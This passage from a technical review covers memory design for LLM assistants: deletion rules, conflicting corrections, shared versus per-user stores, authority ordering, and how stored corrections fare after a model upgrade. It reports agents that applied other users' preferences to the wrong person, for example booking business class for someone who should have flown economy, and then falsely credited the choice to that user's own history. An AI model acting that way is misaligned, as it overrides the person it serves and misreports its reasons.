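*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares simple and complex deletion rules on ALFWorld. The complex rules score each entry on features such as its age, success, similarity to other entries and past usefulness, and delete the lowest-scoring ones. When the memory contained only the agent's own attempts, the choice of rule hardly mattered. An agent limited to 50 entries completed 192 of 200 tasks with one of the complex rules, the same number as an agent that kept everything. It completed 190 when it deleted the oldest entries instead.

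The rules differed more when the researcher added three failed attempts for every real one. Deleting the oldest entries reduced the relevant share of the five retrieved entries from 15.8% to 3.8%, while the scoring rule hardly changed it (16.9% to 16.6%). The agents still completed 94 and 97 of 100 tasks, too small a difference to be conclusive from a single run. The artificial failures also favoured the scoring rule, which used success as one of its features.

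For household tasks, deleting the oldest entries may work well because newer entries often contain the same information. This overlap is less likely with human corrections. If a user mentioned an allergy once, two years ago, the memory may hold only one copy of that fact, and its age doesn't make it less important.

### Do these results apply to human feedback?

These experiments used agents' records of tasks, and none tested what happens when a system repeatedly merges real people's corrections. The same kinds of error seem likely, but they could do much more or less damage.

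The main advantage of human corrections is that they are shorter. At 40 tokens each, 400 corrections take up 16,000 tokens, compared with about 250,000 for 400 puzzles with solutions. Keeping the original corrections therefore takes little space, even if most stay out of the prompt. Summarising also saves less, because a correction is often already a short, general rule. The equivalent of an agent's raw record would be the user's exact words and the request that prompted them.

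Summarising can also damage short entries more easily, because a correction may state its condition in three words, while a long record may repeat the same evidence in several places. Corrections usually arrive one at a time and concern different subjects, and in the puzzle tests, small updates and mixed subjects made the lessons worse.

The harder problem is that many corrections can't be checked against a known answer. Zhang and colleagues found that when labelling terms in financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% if it could see the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% if it couldn't. On financial calculations, ACE improved accuracy even without the answers, so the effect depends on the task. But a comment that an email sounded cold has no correct answer to check against. A system can't easily tell whether a merged rule about tone is accurate, or whether using it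 improved the next email. The strict filter and the scores for past usefulness both depend on these judgements.

For human feedback, the safest approach on this evidence is to keep every original correction and occasionally write a new summary from all of them, instead of repeatedly editing the old summary. This takes more computation as the memory grows, and the summary can still be wrong, but the person who made the corrections can check it. In the invented example, the assistant could have asked the manager whether she always preferred prose to lists, and she could have said no before the rule replaced her three corrections.

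## What happens when stored corrections contradict each other?

A store that keeps every original correction also keeps every contradiction between them. Two entries can contradict each other for four reasons, each of which calls for a different response:

- A user has changed their mind. A translator asks for literal translations in spring and freer ones in autumn. The newer entry should replace the older one.
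- Both entries hold, but in different circumstances. An accountant wants exact figures in the ledger and rounded figures on slides. Both entries should stay, with their conditions attached.
- Two users want different things. One editor in a shared office wants a comma before the "and" in a list, and a colleague doesn't. Both entries should stay, each with its author's name.
- One entry is mistaken. Someone has written that the museum closes on Mondays, when it closes on Tuesdays. The false entry should go, even if it is the newer one.

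No single rule handles all four cases. If the system always follows the newest entry, it will apply the accountant's remark about slides to the ledger and round the figures there, and it can replace the true closing day with a false one.

The wording of two contradictory entries often doesn't show why they conflict. "Use exact figures" and "round the figures" could come from one accountant who changed her mind, one accountant working on two kinds of document, or two different accountants. The software can distinguish these cases only if it saved who wrote each entry, when, and for what kind of document.

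*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, defines a preference by exactly these details:

p(u, c, a, t)

where u is the user, c the context (such as work or personal life), a the aspect of the assistant's behaviour, and t the time. Two entries compete only if all four match. The translator's entries differ in t, the accountant's in c and the editors' in u. If all four match and the entries still disagree, one of them is probably mistaken, or the contexts are too broad. "Work" would cover both the ledger and the slides, for example.

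When *MindMemOS* classifies a correction as applying only in a particular scenario, it stores those conditions along with the correction.

### Why retrieval returns both sides

Contradictory entries are usually about the same subject and share most of their words. "Put a comma before 'and'" and "Don't put a comma before 'and'" differ by one word, so a word-matching retriever scores them almost equally. Embeddings also tend to place such pairs close together because they share a topic. Madaan and colleagues anticipated this problem with the example of a poet who wants "similar to" to mean "sounding alike".

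*VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of assistants that order food and book travel, shows the problem in one simulated user's history. Plain similarity search returned the records closest to each request and could not rank outdated ones lower. A second memory system kept an evolving summary, which crossed out the user's old liking for spicy food and pork. This system scored 0.18 higher over her 20 tasks. Most of that gap arose because the search failed to return relevant preferences, so contradictions explain only part of it.

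A simple illustration shows how contradictions could accumulate. Suppose any two entries on a topic conflict with probability p. With n entries there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of conflicting pairs is

p × n(n − 1)/2

The table uses an invented value of 1% for p and treats the pairs as independent.

| Entries on the topic | Expected conflicting pairs | Chance that a given entry conflicts with another |
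|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 9% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | over 99.9% |

When all entries are on one topic, having ten times as many produces roughly a hundred times as many conflicts. If 1,000 entries were spread evenly over 50 topics, the expected number of conflicts would be 95. If new topics appeared as fast as new entries, conflicts would grow only in proportion to the number of entries.

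The base model also receives only the entries the retriever returns. Five entries form ten pairs, so with the same p, about one prompt in ten would contain a conflict, however large the store is. The real rate is probably higher, because similarity search favours entries on the same point. Even so, the quadratic growth is mainly a problem for software designed to find and resolve every contradiction in the store.

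### When a user changes their mind

Psychologists use the term proactive interference for cases in which older memories make newer ones harder to recall. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for a similar effect. They gave each model a series of updates to the same items and asked for the latest values. Each doubling of the number of earlier updates lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points.

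For example, a hypothetical model that scored 95% after two updates and 90% after four would score about 85% after eight and 80% after 16. The first few revisions of a preference would lower the score as much as the next dozen. In the actual tests, the current value was always in the prompt, so better retrieval alone wouldn't have helped. Newer models may tolerate more updates, but the result is a good reason to remove replaced entries before they reach the prompt.

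Software has to detect outdated entries before it can remove them. *STALE* (2026) tests this with implicit conflicts, where new information invalidates an old memory without directly contradicting it. A hypothetical example is a user who once asked for cycling routes and now mentions having sold the bike. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%, Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.3%, and most dedicated memory systems scored below 10%.

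*STALE* also found that a model could recognise an outdated memory and still fail to act on the new information. *HorizonBench* (2026) studies a similar problem, using life events that imply a new preference before the user has stated it.

Models do better when a preference expires. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 79.9% on such cases with a written memory, compared with 73.1% with the full history in its prompt. It still relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time.

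That benchmark also shows why recency is an unreliable guide. In 77% of its 1,554 preference histories, users kept reinforcing the preference, which is the easiest case. A sudden burst of interest is harder to interpret, because someone who spends a week looking at cots may be expecting a child or buying a single present.

The simplest resolution rule is that the latest entry wins. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) builds this rule into one of its tests, which counts an answer as correct only if it follows the newer of two preferences. *FadeMem* (2026) applies a softer version. A language model compares each new entry with similar ones in the store, and if two contradict each other, the system multiplies the older entry's strength by

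exp(−ρ × min(Δ/W, 1))

where Δ is the age difference in days, W is a fixed window, and ρ sets how strongly the new entry suppresses the old. With invented settings of ρ = 1 and W = 30, an entry 15 days older keeps 61% of its strength, and one 30 or more days older keeps 37%. An entry written a few minutes earlier keeps almost all of it. The formula therefore does little for a user who misspeaks and immediately corrects the mistake.

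When two entries conflict, following the latest one takes little compute and is usually right if the user has changed their mind. But it also treats a passing request as a lasting change and loses any exceptions recorded in the older entry. If the system deletes the older entry, it also loses the record that the user withdrew something.

*HabitusMem* (2026) describes an agent that had to choose between answers that differed only in whether they appealed to a preference the user had withdrawn. The memory still held the preference, marked as retracted, so the agent could recognise it in three different paraphrases and avoid all of them. If the record had been deleted, the agent would have had nothing to compare the paraphrases with, and it might have followed the preference if the record had been kept without the mark.

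Marking entries as withdrawn is therefore safer than deleting them, though it saves no space. *MindMemOS* similarly keeps successive versions of a preference on a timeline. When it is unclear which of two entries came first, the system favors linking them over archiving one.

### Should each user have a separate store?

Giving each user a separate store prevents contradictions between users, because the retriever never searches anyone else's entries. One user's entries can still contradict each other if the user changes their mind, makes corrections for different circumstances or makes a mistake.

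The system must also identify the user correctly. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, Lum and Zhang (2026) found that different people's memories got mixed up when several trials ran at once and the system used an agent's identifier instead of the user's.

The larger problem is that colleagues don't benefit from each other's corrections. If one tells the assistant the museum's correct closing day, the others each have to tell it too.

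In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise called ShareMem, which keeps each user's preferences private and shares only procedures between users. A shared procedure might tell the agent to check how a user likes a drink before ordering it, and the agent would then find "extra ice" in that user's own store.

In a web-navigation test where users had no past experience with the websites involved, ShareMem raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 points over separate stores, depending on the model. ShareMem helped new users most. When the researchers used one of the models to test users with more relevant experience of their own, the gain fell from 4.1 points to 1.3 when users' own histories covered about half of the tasks' websites, and to nothing when they covered nearly all of them.

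The researchers also tried sharing the preferences themselves. Each search gave the agent up to ten preferences, with at least seven places normally reserved for the current user's own. Labels showed whose each preference was, and the prompt described other people's as weak hints. For tasks such as ordering and booking, it also instructed the agent never to copy other users' exact preferences into its final actions.

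Agents sometimes applied one user's preferences to another anyway. One user's memory specified milk tea with extra ice, but the agent ordered it hot, as another user had once done, and attributed the choice to the first user's past preference. Another agent bought a business-class ticket to Seoul for someone who should have flown economy, after seeing that a different user preferred business class.

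Hu and colleagues audited failed tasks in which the agent had seen other people's preferences, and confirmed this kind of misuse in 235 of 6,809 service tasks (3.5%) and 166 of 4,904 coding tasks (3.4%). The rate varied by model and reached 10.7% for Gemma 4 on the coding tasks. The rate across all tasks would be lower, because these are shares of failed tasks. But the audit may have undercounted misuse, because one language model did all the screening and nobody measured how many cases it missed.

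Sharing preferences also lowered some scores. On the coding tasks, Gemma scored 50.1 with everyone's preferences available, 56.9 with only the current user's preferences, and 57.6 with ShareMem. Reserving places for the current user's entries among those retrieved helped. When the researchers instead ranked everyone's preferences by similarity alone, fewer than two of the ten retrieved entries belonged to the current user on average, and performance fell.

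### Choosing an audience for each entry

*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) presents MIXUA, a system in which a language model decides who should be able to read each entry. It has four scopes: one user working with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, and everyone.

They tested it with five synthetic users and seven agents on programming and spreadsheet tasks. Each user also had four preferences about a summary document, such as its filename and date format, and stated them only in the first of three rounds. The table shows how many more tasks the agents passed with a memory than without one, and how often they followed the preferences in later rounds.

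| Memory | Gain in tasks passed (points) | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11% |
| One store per user and agent | 4.3 | 80% |
| One store per user | 8.8 | 37% |
| One store for everyone | 11.5 | 11% |
| MIXUA with regular reviews | 16.3 | 89% |

The shared store received no private material from users. Adding that material raised its score by 13.2 points, but agents still followed only 15% of the preferences.

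The figure for one store per user is probably low because that store also has to hold all the lessons about tasks, which compete with the preferences for space in the prompt. When the agents saw only the user-level part of MIXUA's memory, they followed up to 91% of the preferences.

One of the synthetic users wanted the same layout from every agent but a different date format from some of them. MIXUA saved the common layout once, then added separate entries for two agents with their own date formats and a warning that the user's other agents used a different format. The dates were correct in 26 of 27 documents from one group of agents and in every scored document from the other two agents. This is the same problem the accountant had with ledgers and slides, and limiting entries to particular agents solved it without discarding either instruction.

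Wang and colleagues then compared populations of 5, 20 and 100 users, with one run of each size.

| Users | Gain with MIXUA (points) | Gain with one store for everyone (points) | Early preferences followed with MIXUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 89% |
| 20 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 82% |
| 100 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 78% |

The last column covers only users who had stated their preferences in the first round. MIXUA kept most of these preferences even with 100 users, but it no longer passed more tasks than the single shared store. Each size was run only once, so that reversal could be due to chance.

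The test also doesn't show what would happen if 100 people each stored years of corrections. The amount of user-level memory delivered per task fell from about 15,500 characters with five users to 2,200 with 100, which suggests that each person had a shorter history.

MIXUA also has no scope between one user and everyone, so a team's convention reaches either too few people or too many. Wang and colleagues leave group scopes to future work.

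No arrangement of stores can settle a disagreement about a shared product. If the two editors are writing one museum catalogue, it can follow only one editor's preference about the comma.

### Majority rule

A vote works best when people disagree about a fact. If three people each have an independent 70% chance of being right about the museum's closing day, the majority is right 78% of the time. With five people, that rises to 84%. The improvement depends on independence, so if everyone copied the same outdated leaflet, the majority would be wrong too.

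On matters of taste, a majority rule tells the assistant what most people want, at the minority's expense. It can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose three colleagues rank formats as follows:

- prose, then table, then list;
- table, then list, then prose;
- list, then prose, then table.

Two of the three people prefer prose to a table, two prefer a table to a list, and two prefer a list to prose, so whichever format the assistant chooses, two of them would prefer a different one.

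The system would also need to count people instead of entries, or a colleague who complains ten times would get ten votes. Ordinary retrieval can have the same effect without a vote, because ten similar complaints may fill all the space for corrections in the prompt. None of the multi-user studies above tested a vote over stored corrections, so it's unclear how well one would work.

### Explicit authority

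Another option is to rank the sources of entries in advance. The system in *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) ranks team memories above individual ones when they conflict. Between memories of the same type, it favors those that are still valid and breaks ties by how recently they were maintained. ShareMem instead ranks the current user's preferences above everyone else's.

Each order makes sense for some subjects. A team's house style should probably decide about commas in the catalogue, while the person drinking the tea should decide about the ice. Any fixed order will be wrong for some entries, so developers may have to set the order by subject.

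Models also have to apply the order correctly. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on requests from simulated colleagues with different levels of authority. In one example, a chief executive ordered a halt to model development, while an engineer asked to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The model had to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out.

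The researchers scored the choice with F1, which penalises both accepting a request the model should refuse and refusing one it should accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9. GPT-5.4 scored only 74.4, so some recent models still often chose wrongly.

Conflict also made models worse at carrying out the instructions. The table shows their accuracy when the requests agreed and when they conflicted.

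| Model | Requests agree | Requests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |

In this test, the prompt contained all the requests and information about who had made them. A memory would have to save that information with every correction and update it when people change jobs.

Yang and colleagues caution that their fixed hierarchy is part of the test, not a recommendation. They argue that authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. A system that considers only seniority could reinforce existing inequalities of power. It would also ignore relevant knowledge from junior people, such as a guide who knows when the museum is closed.

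### Asking the user

Often the store doesn't contain enough information to resolve a contradiction, and the best response is to ask for clarification. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) presents TANGLE, a test of such conflicts that scores models on whether they notice the conflict, reason about its source, express suitable confidence, seek the missing information and stay faithful to the stored entries. The models' main weakness was in seeking clarification.

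The best time to ask about a contradiction is probably when the system saves the new entry. *Memanto* (2026) describes a memory that checks for contradictions at that point. If it already holds a project deadline of April 15 and receives one of May 1, it lets the agent replace the old entry, keep the old entry, or keep both and flag them for human review. The person who gave the new date is usually still in the conversation, so the agent can settle the matter with one question. If a colleague gave the old date, they may not be available.

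Memanto and FadeMem check a new entry for contradictions only against entries that resemble it. They can miss contradictions expressed in different words, for the same reason that a retriever misses the link between a false time sheet and a lie to one's parents. They are also likely to miss implicit conflicts like those in *STALE*.

Asking the user to resolve a contradiction takes up their time, and people store corrections partly to avoid repeating themselves. If an assistant asked about every contradiction, the number of questions could grow as fast as the number of conflicting pairs. A developer could limit questions to contradictions that affect the current answer and where a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, a possible change to a nut allergy would justify interrupting the user more than a conflict over a comma in an internal note, which the assistant could leave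 alone.

### Checking entries for consistency

Software can also compare many entries at once and look for the set that fits together best. Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, applied this to a language model's own beliefs about the world. An early draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), describes a system that does this without changing the model's weights. It stores the model's answers and uses a constraint solver to flip those that clash significantly with others. It then asks the model about those beliefs again, with other relevant beliefs in the prompt.

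In the museum, three entries might record that the building is closed on Mondays, that school groups visit only when it is open, and that a school group comes every Monday. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. A pairwise check would miss the conflict, while a solver could find it and mark the entry with the least support as false.

That entry might still be the correct one, because several mistaken entries that agree can outweigh a single accurate correction. The solver also needs rules about which statements are incompatible, and these rules are much harder to write for remarks about tone than for opening hours.

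The method works less well for preferences than for facts. A preference for exact figures and a preference for rounded ones are inconsistent only if they apply to the same document. If a solver flipped one of them, it would record a preference the user never expressed. When personal corrections seem inconsistent, asking the user is probably more useful than changing one automatically.

### Moral and political disagreements

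Suppose two colleagues share an assistant that drafts a hospital's public leaflets. One has stored an instruction to write "assisted dying" and the other to write "assisted suicide", and each thinks the other's term is biased. A retriever can find both entries, but their similarity to the request doesn't indicate which term the leaflet should use.

There are several positions on what an assistant should do in such cases:

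- Each user should get their own preferred wording, within limits that apply to everyone. Critics worry that assistants would then reinforce whatever people already believe, and a shared leaflet still needs one wording.
- The assistant should combine everyone's views, by a vote or by looking for wording that most people can accept. This can leave a minority permanently overruled.
- A legitimate authority, such as a legislature or the hospital's board, should decide. People may disagree about which authority is legitimate, or think that it has decided wrongly.
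- The assistant should stay neutral and describe the main views. But someone still has to choose which views to include, and some claims may not deserve equal treatment.
- Some moral claims are correct whoever disagrees, so a moral correction can be mistaken just as a closing day can. This leaves open who should judge which claims those are.

Yang and colleagues' general formula for serving several users makes the underlying choice visible. The assistant picks the permitted action a that maximises

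Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(a)

where Uᵢ(a) measures how well the action serves user i, and wᵢ is the priority given to that user. The weights come from outside the formula, as do the rules about which actions are permitted. Training a model on everyone's feedback doesn't avoid the choice either, since it usually reduces their preferences to a single score.

A memory can at least keep the disagreement visible by storing both instructions with their authors' names. Whoever is responsible for the leaflet can then choose between them. If the software applies a rule such as "latest wins" before the model writes the draft, that person may never learn that the instructions conflicted.

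## Do old corrections still work after the model is replaced?

A correction can go out of date even if the person who wrote it hasn't changed their mind, because developers keep replacing the base model. Madaan and colleagues built MemPrompt on the assumption that a fixed model makes similar errors on similar inputs, so feedback on one error also helps with the next. A new model makes different errors, so after an upgrade an old correction may still be necessary, may be redundant, or may cause a mistake the new model wouldn't otherwise make.

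GPT-3 needed a correction saying that "similar to" means "with similar meaning". A current model would almost certainly look for a synonym without it, so that entry now only takes up space in the prompt. The poet who wants "similar to" to mean "sounding alike" still needs an entry, because no improvement in the model would reveal what this particular user means.

### Preferences and patches

Entries that record what a person wants should still apply after the model is replaced. If a dentist tells her AI assistant to address patients by their surname, the instruction is just as valid for the next model.

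Other entries correct the habits of one particular model. Suppose the dentist also writes, "Your appointment reminders are too long, cut them by half." The old model wrote 200-word reminders, and the correction brought them down to the 100 words she wanted. The new model writes 90-word reminders without any correction. If it applies the old entry, it cuts them to 45 words and leaves out the practice's address.

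Corrections such as "half the length", "shorter", "warmer" or "more careful" compare the desired answer with what the old model wrote, so they can mislead a new model that writes differently. "Keep reminders to about 100 words" would still work after the upgrade because it doesn't depend on the old answer. If the memory store kept the old answer along with the correction, someone can still work out what "half the length" meant.

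*Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) describes a similar problem that arises when the task changes instead of the model. A stored procedure can be relevant to a task and still rest on an assumption that no longer holds.

People rarely record which of their instructions are patches. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,957 revisions to the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. Only 0.4% of the revisions named a model version in their summary line. An annotator labelled a sample of 120 by hand and found that 4.2% were aimed at a particular model or platform. Programmers may have made other revisions for the same reason without recording it, in which case the next developer can't tell which rules to reconsider.

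### When one model inherits another's memory

Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this kind of handover directly in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They wrote 48 artificial histories of an agent's work, with 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so no model could have learned them in training and software could check them exactly.

The two models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are similar in size but come from different developers. Each took a turn as the old model and as the new one. The researchers compared four kinds of memory:

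- the full history, placed in the prompt;
- the history cut into chunks of about 512 characters, with a retriever choosing the eight closest to the question;
- notes in which a model summarised the history, up to a limit of 128 KiB;
- records with a fixed form, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", where the model only filled in the values.

The full history and the chunks keep the original text, so it doesn't matter which model was in use when the system saved them. For the notes and the records, Goyal and Ray tested each model with a memory it had written and with one it had inherited, and compared its accuracy.

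| Memory | Model answering | Own memory | Inherited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed-form records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed-form records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

They measure what survives the handover as

retained performance = (accuracy with inherited memory − chance) / (accuracy with own memory − chance)

Random guessing would score practically zero here. Based on the averages in the table, Qwen retained about 72% of its performance with Llama's notes, while Llama reached 126% of its performance with Qwen's.

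Before collecting the main results, the researchers predicted that inherited notes would reduce retained performance by more than five points, averaged over both directions of model replacement. Instead, it rose by an average of 1.5 points, because a large gain in one direction slightly outweighed a large loss in the other. A developer upgrades in only one direction, so this average is a poor guide to the effect of an upgrade.

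The difference between the directions probably comes from the quality of the notes, since the new model can't recover what the old model left out. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, while Llama's kept only 64.5% even though they were longer.

The fixed records transferred almost perfectly, but Goyal and Ray designed the form around the facts in these histories. Such a form would easily fit opening hours, but not a remark that a condolence letter sounded too cheerful.

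### Where the information was lost

To locate the losses, the researchers ran three versions of the test. In the first, the model used the memory normally. In the second, they gave it the exact stored items that contained the answer, and in the third, the original event. The improvement from the first version to the second measures the loss from retrieval, and the improvement from the second to the third measures the loss from writing. Any remaining errors count as reading losses, including those due to hard questions.

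| Memory | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Lost in reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 46.7 points | 3.6 | 8.1 | 58.4 |
| Retrieved chunks | 0.5 points | 36.4 | 8.1 | 45.0 |

These figures break down all the errors, including those a model made with its own memory, so they don't isolate the loss from upgrading. They suggest that a developer should check the notes or the retriever before blaming the new model. The retriever was basic, with no word matching or reranking, so retrieval would probably account for a smaller share of the errors in a better system.

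Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the old notes. Having the new model rewrite them in its own style didn't help. Rewriting them without access to the full history didn't restore 90% of the accuracy the new model had with its own notes for any of the 48 histories. With the full history, Qwen reached that target for 34 histories, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama reached it for none because it hit its output limit every time.

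This is good evidence for keeping people's original words through an upgrade. But the memories held facts, such as a project code, which can't become redundant or harmful because a new model has different habits. The study therefore tests whether information carries over to a new model, but doesn't test what happens when corrections for the old model's habits become outdated. It also covers only one pair of small models, and larger ones might take better notes.

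### Why a new embedding model needs a new index

Replacing the base model doesn't affect the embeddings, because the base model receives only the text of the retrieved entries. Replacing the embedding model does affect them, because each embedding model arranges texts in its own way and its embeddings can't be compared with another model's.

As a toy example, suppose the old model represents an entry about refunds as (1, 0) and one about tone as (0, 1). The new model uses the two numbers the other way round, so it represents a question about refunds as (0, 1). This exactly matches the old embedding of the entry about tone, so the search returns that entry instead of the one about refunds, even though each model is consistent on its own.

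Goyal and Ray tested a milder case by replacing version 1.0 of an embedding model, bge-large-en, with version 1.5. Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so a database accepts a mixture of old and new embeddings without an error. Accuracy was 42.6% with the old index, 47.5% with half the entries re-embedded, and 54.5% with all of them re-embedded.

In the mixed index, combining the two versions reduced the gain by only about one point more than expected from doing half the upgrade. A proportional gain would have been 5.95 points, and the actual gain was 4.96. The paper presents this as losing nearly 60% of the possible gain, but that figure includes the 50% expected from stopping halfway. The two versions are similar, however, with a cosine similarity of 0.904 between their embeddings. Two unrelated models could be as incompatible as those in the toy example.

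The safe procedure is to build a complete second index, test it and then switch over. This is cheap, at about $0.013 per history in the study. Developers also need to reset any similarity threshold, such as MemPrompt's 0.9, because a new embedding model may score typical matches higher or lower.

### Better models can still break old cases

Evidence from another task shows how much a model upgrade can change the effect of an unchanged prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studies models that grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. The task involves no memory, but the grading prompt is like a stored correction in that people wrote it for one model and then gave it to the next.

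The researchers counted a regression whenever the old model gave the same grade as the human graders and the new model didn't. The table shows results for a simple prompt on two datasets.

| Upgrade | Regressions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | 56–60% | 36–39% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 | 22.6% | 58–59% | 43–49% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% | 23–24% | 36–41% |
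| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | 45–52% | 47–51% |

The percentages must be shares of all the graded passages, although the paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct grades. The old model, GPT-4o Mini, was correct about 58% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct grades would lower accuracy by at most 16 points, but accuracy fell by 20 to 22. On that reading, the Qwen upgrade broke about 38% of the cases the old model had got right.

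In the Llama upgrade, accuracy rose by about 15 points, but the new model got more than a quarter of the cases the old model had got right wrong. An average score therefore isn't enough for someone who relies on a particular correction, because it can rise even if that correction has stopped working.

The effect also depended on the prompt. With a more detailed prompt that broke the grading into separate questions, GPT-5 Mini was more accurate than GPT-4o Mini. So a developer can't assume that a new model will follow one set of instructions well because it followed another set well.

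In the Gemini Flash models, 31% of the regressions with the simple prompt came from giving too much weight to one detail, and 14% from applying the criteria too strictly. Another language model made these diagnoses, and humans checked only 50 cases. A newer model could likewise apply a stored correction more literally than its author intended.

### Evidence that memories do transfer

Agent Skill Evolution provides the most encouraging evidence. Wang, Zhao and their co-authors gave 16 open models a request that needed a rule the maintainers of a coding instruction file had added. They tested each model with the file from before the addition and the file from after it. The newer file raised compliance by 41 percentage points on average, and by between 34 and 45 points for every model, from a 2023 Mistral model to 2026 Qwen models.

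Older and newer models in the same family gained about equally. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, and a difference of more than about 8 points is unlikely. Most of the gain came from rules that named a command or file the old version hadn't mentioned. Such rules stay useful after the model is replaced because no model can guess a project's private conventions.

Lessons about how to solve problems transfer less reliably. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a memory built from the attempts of a 32-billion-parameter version. On a set of maths problems, the smaller model scored 52.2% with no memory, 50.6% with the larger model's memory and 60.0% with a memory of its own attempts. On one set of programming problems, the larger model's memory lowered its score from 42.7% to 34.1%. On two other sets, that memory raised its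 score by about a point.

In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had seven models write notes for each other. On two sets of questions, models scored 13.7 and 25.9 points higher with their own notes than with notes from other models. Every model both wrote and read notes, so differences in ability should largely cancel out. The size of the effect is uncertain, because *Rosetta Memory* used only 34 questions per set and Goyal and Ray's two models showed no such advantage on average.

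In Rosetta Memory, adapting the notes to the new reader nearly doubled the average score on both sets, whereas restyling didn't help in Goyal and Ray's test. This may be because Rosetta Memory's rewriting added information. In one of its examples, the rewriter also saw the source passages and filled in a birth year missing from the original note.

Memories of methods have also helped a different model from the one that produced them. In *Memp* (2025), a memory built from GPT-4o's attempts raised the task completion rate of the smaller Qwen2.5-14B by 5% and saved 1.6 steps per task. But like MemCollab's main comparison, this test moved a memory from a stronger model to a weaker one, the reverse of a normal upgrade.

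*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) tested written instructions for workplace tasks. Instructions developed from one model's attempts gave 36.0% to 59.4% accuracy across models, while instructions that drew on several models gave 73.1%. Weaker models were also better sources of instructions than stronger ones, which is encouraging for upgrades because the old model is usually the weaker one.

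The same study shows that instructions that help one model can make a new one perform worse. On infrastructure tasks, one set of instructions raised the small Gemma 4 E4B's score from 13.8% to 21.2% but lowered GPT 5.4 Mini's from 60.0% to 48.7%. It also raised the larger GPT 5.4's score from 50.0% to 56.3%, so a model's strength alone doesn't predict the effect.

These results support the distinction between preferences and patches. Instructions that supply information a model lacks seem to transfer well, while advice about how to work depends more on the model. None of these studies followed real people's corrections through an upgrade, so this is an inference from related tasks.

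### Why adapters don't carry over

Developers who train corrections into a model often use LoRA, whose added weights form an adapter. A layer of the adapted model computes

y = (W + BA)x

where x is the layer's input, W holds the base model's weights, and B and A are the two small matrices that training adjusts. Training chooses BA to change the behaviour of that particular W. If the next model's layers have a different size, the matrices won't even fit. If they do fit, BA still makes adjustments designed for different weights, with no guarantee of the intended effect.

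Developers normally retrain an adapter for each new base model, although researchers have worked on alternatives, such as the Trans-LoRA method that Goyal and Ray cite. A correction stored as text needs no conversion. The new model can read it immediately, and a person can check whether it still makes sense.

Retraining also requires the original training examples. A team that kept only the adapter would no longer have them, and neither would a team that kept only the summarised notes. A team with a text store can use it to train a new adapter.

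### An upgrade test

Being able to read an old entry doesn't guarantee that the new model will benefit from it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends checking whether a successor system invokes a retained change, follows it and benefits from it. For a memory of corrections, a test could work like this:

1. Copy the store and, if the embedding model is changing too, rebuild the index.
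2. For each entry, collect the request that prompted it, another request to which it applies, and a similar request to which it doesn't.
3. Run the new model on each request with the entry in the prompt and without it. Repeat every run, because answers vary.
4. Check the answers with a program where possible, and otherwise with a language model whose grades a person has spot-checked. Don't replace the grading model during the same upgrade, since Yu and colleagues' results show that its standards could change as well.
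5. Keep, rewrite or retire the entry, using the table below.
6. Run the new model on past requests with the whole revised store and the normal retriever. This can reveal entries that interfere with each other or that the retriever misses.

| Answer without the entry | Answer with the entry | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Keep it |
| Right | Right | Retire a patch, but keep a preference |
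| Right | Wrong | Rewrite or retire it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Rewrite it, or ask its author |

If an entry makes the answer worse on a request it doesn't apply to, its scope is too broad. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* showed that repeated rewriting can damage a memory, so any rewrite should start from the original words of the person who made the correction. An old entry doesn't need testing if a newer one from the same user has already replaced it.

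Testing each entry on its own avoids a mistake in which the developer might delete both copies of a duplicated correction. If the test instead removes one copy at a time from the full memory, each looks redundant because the other still works.

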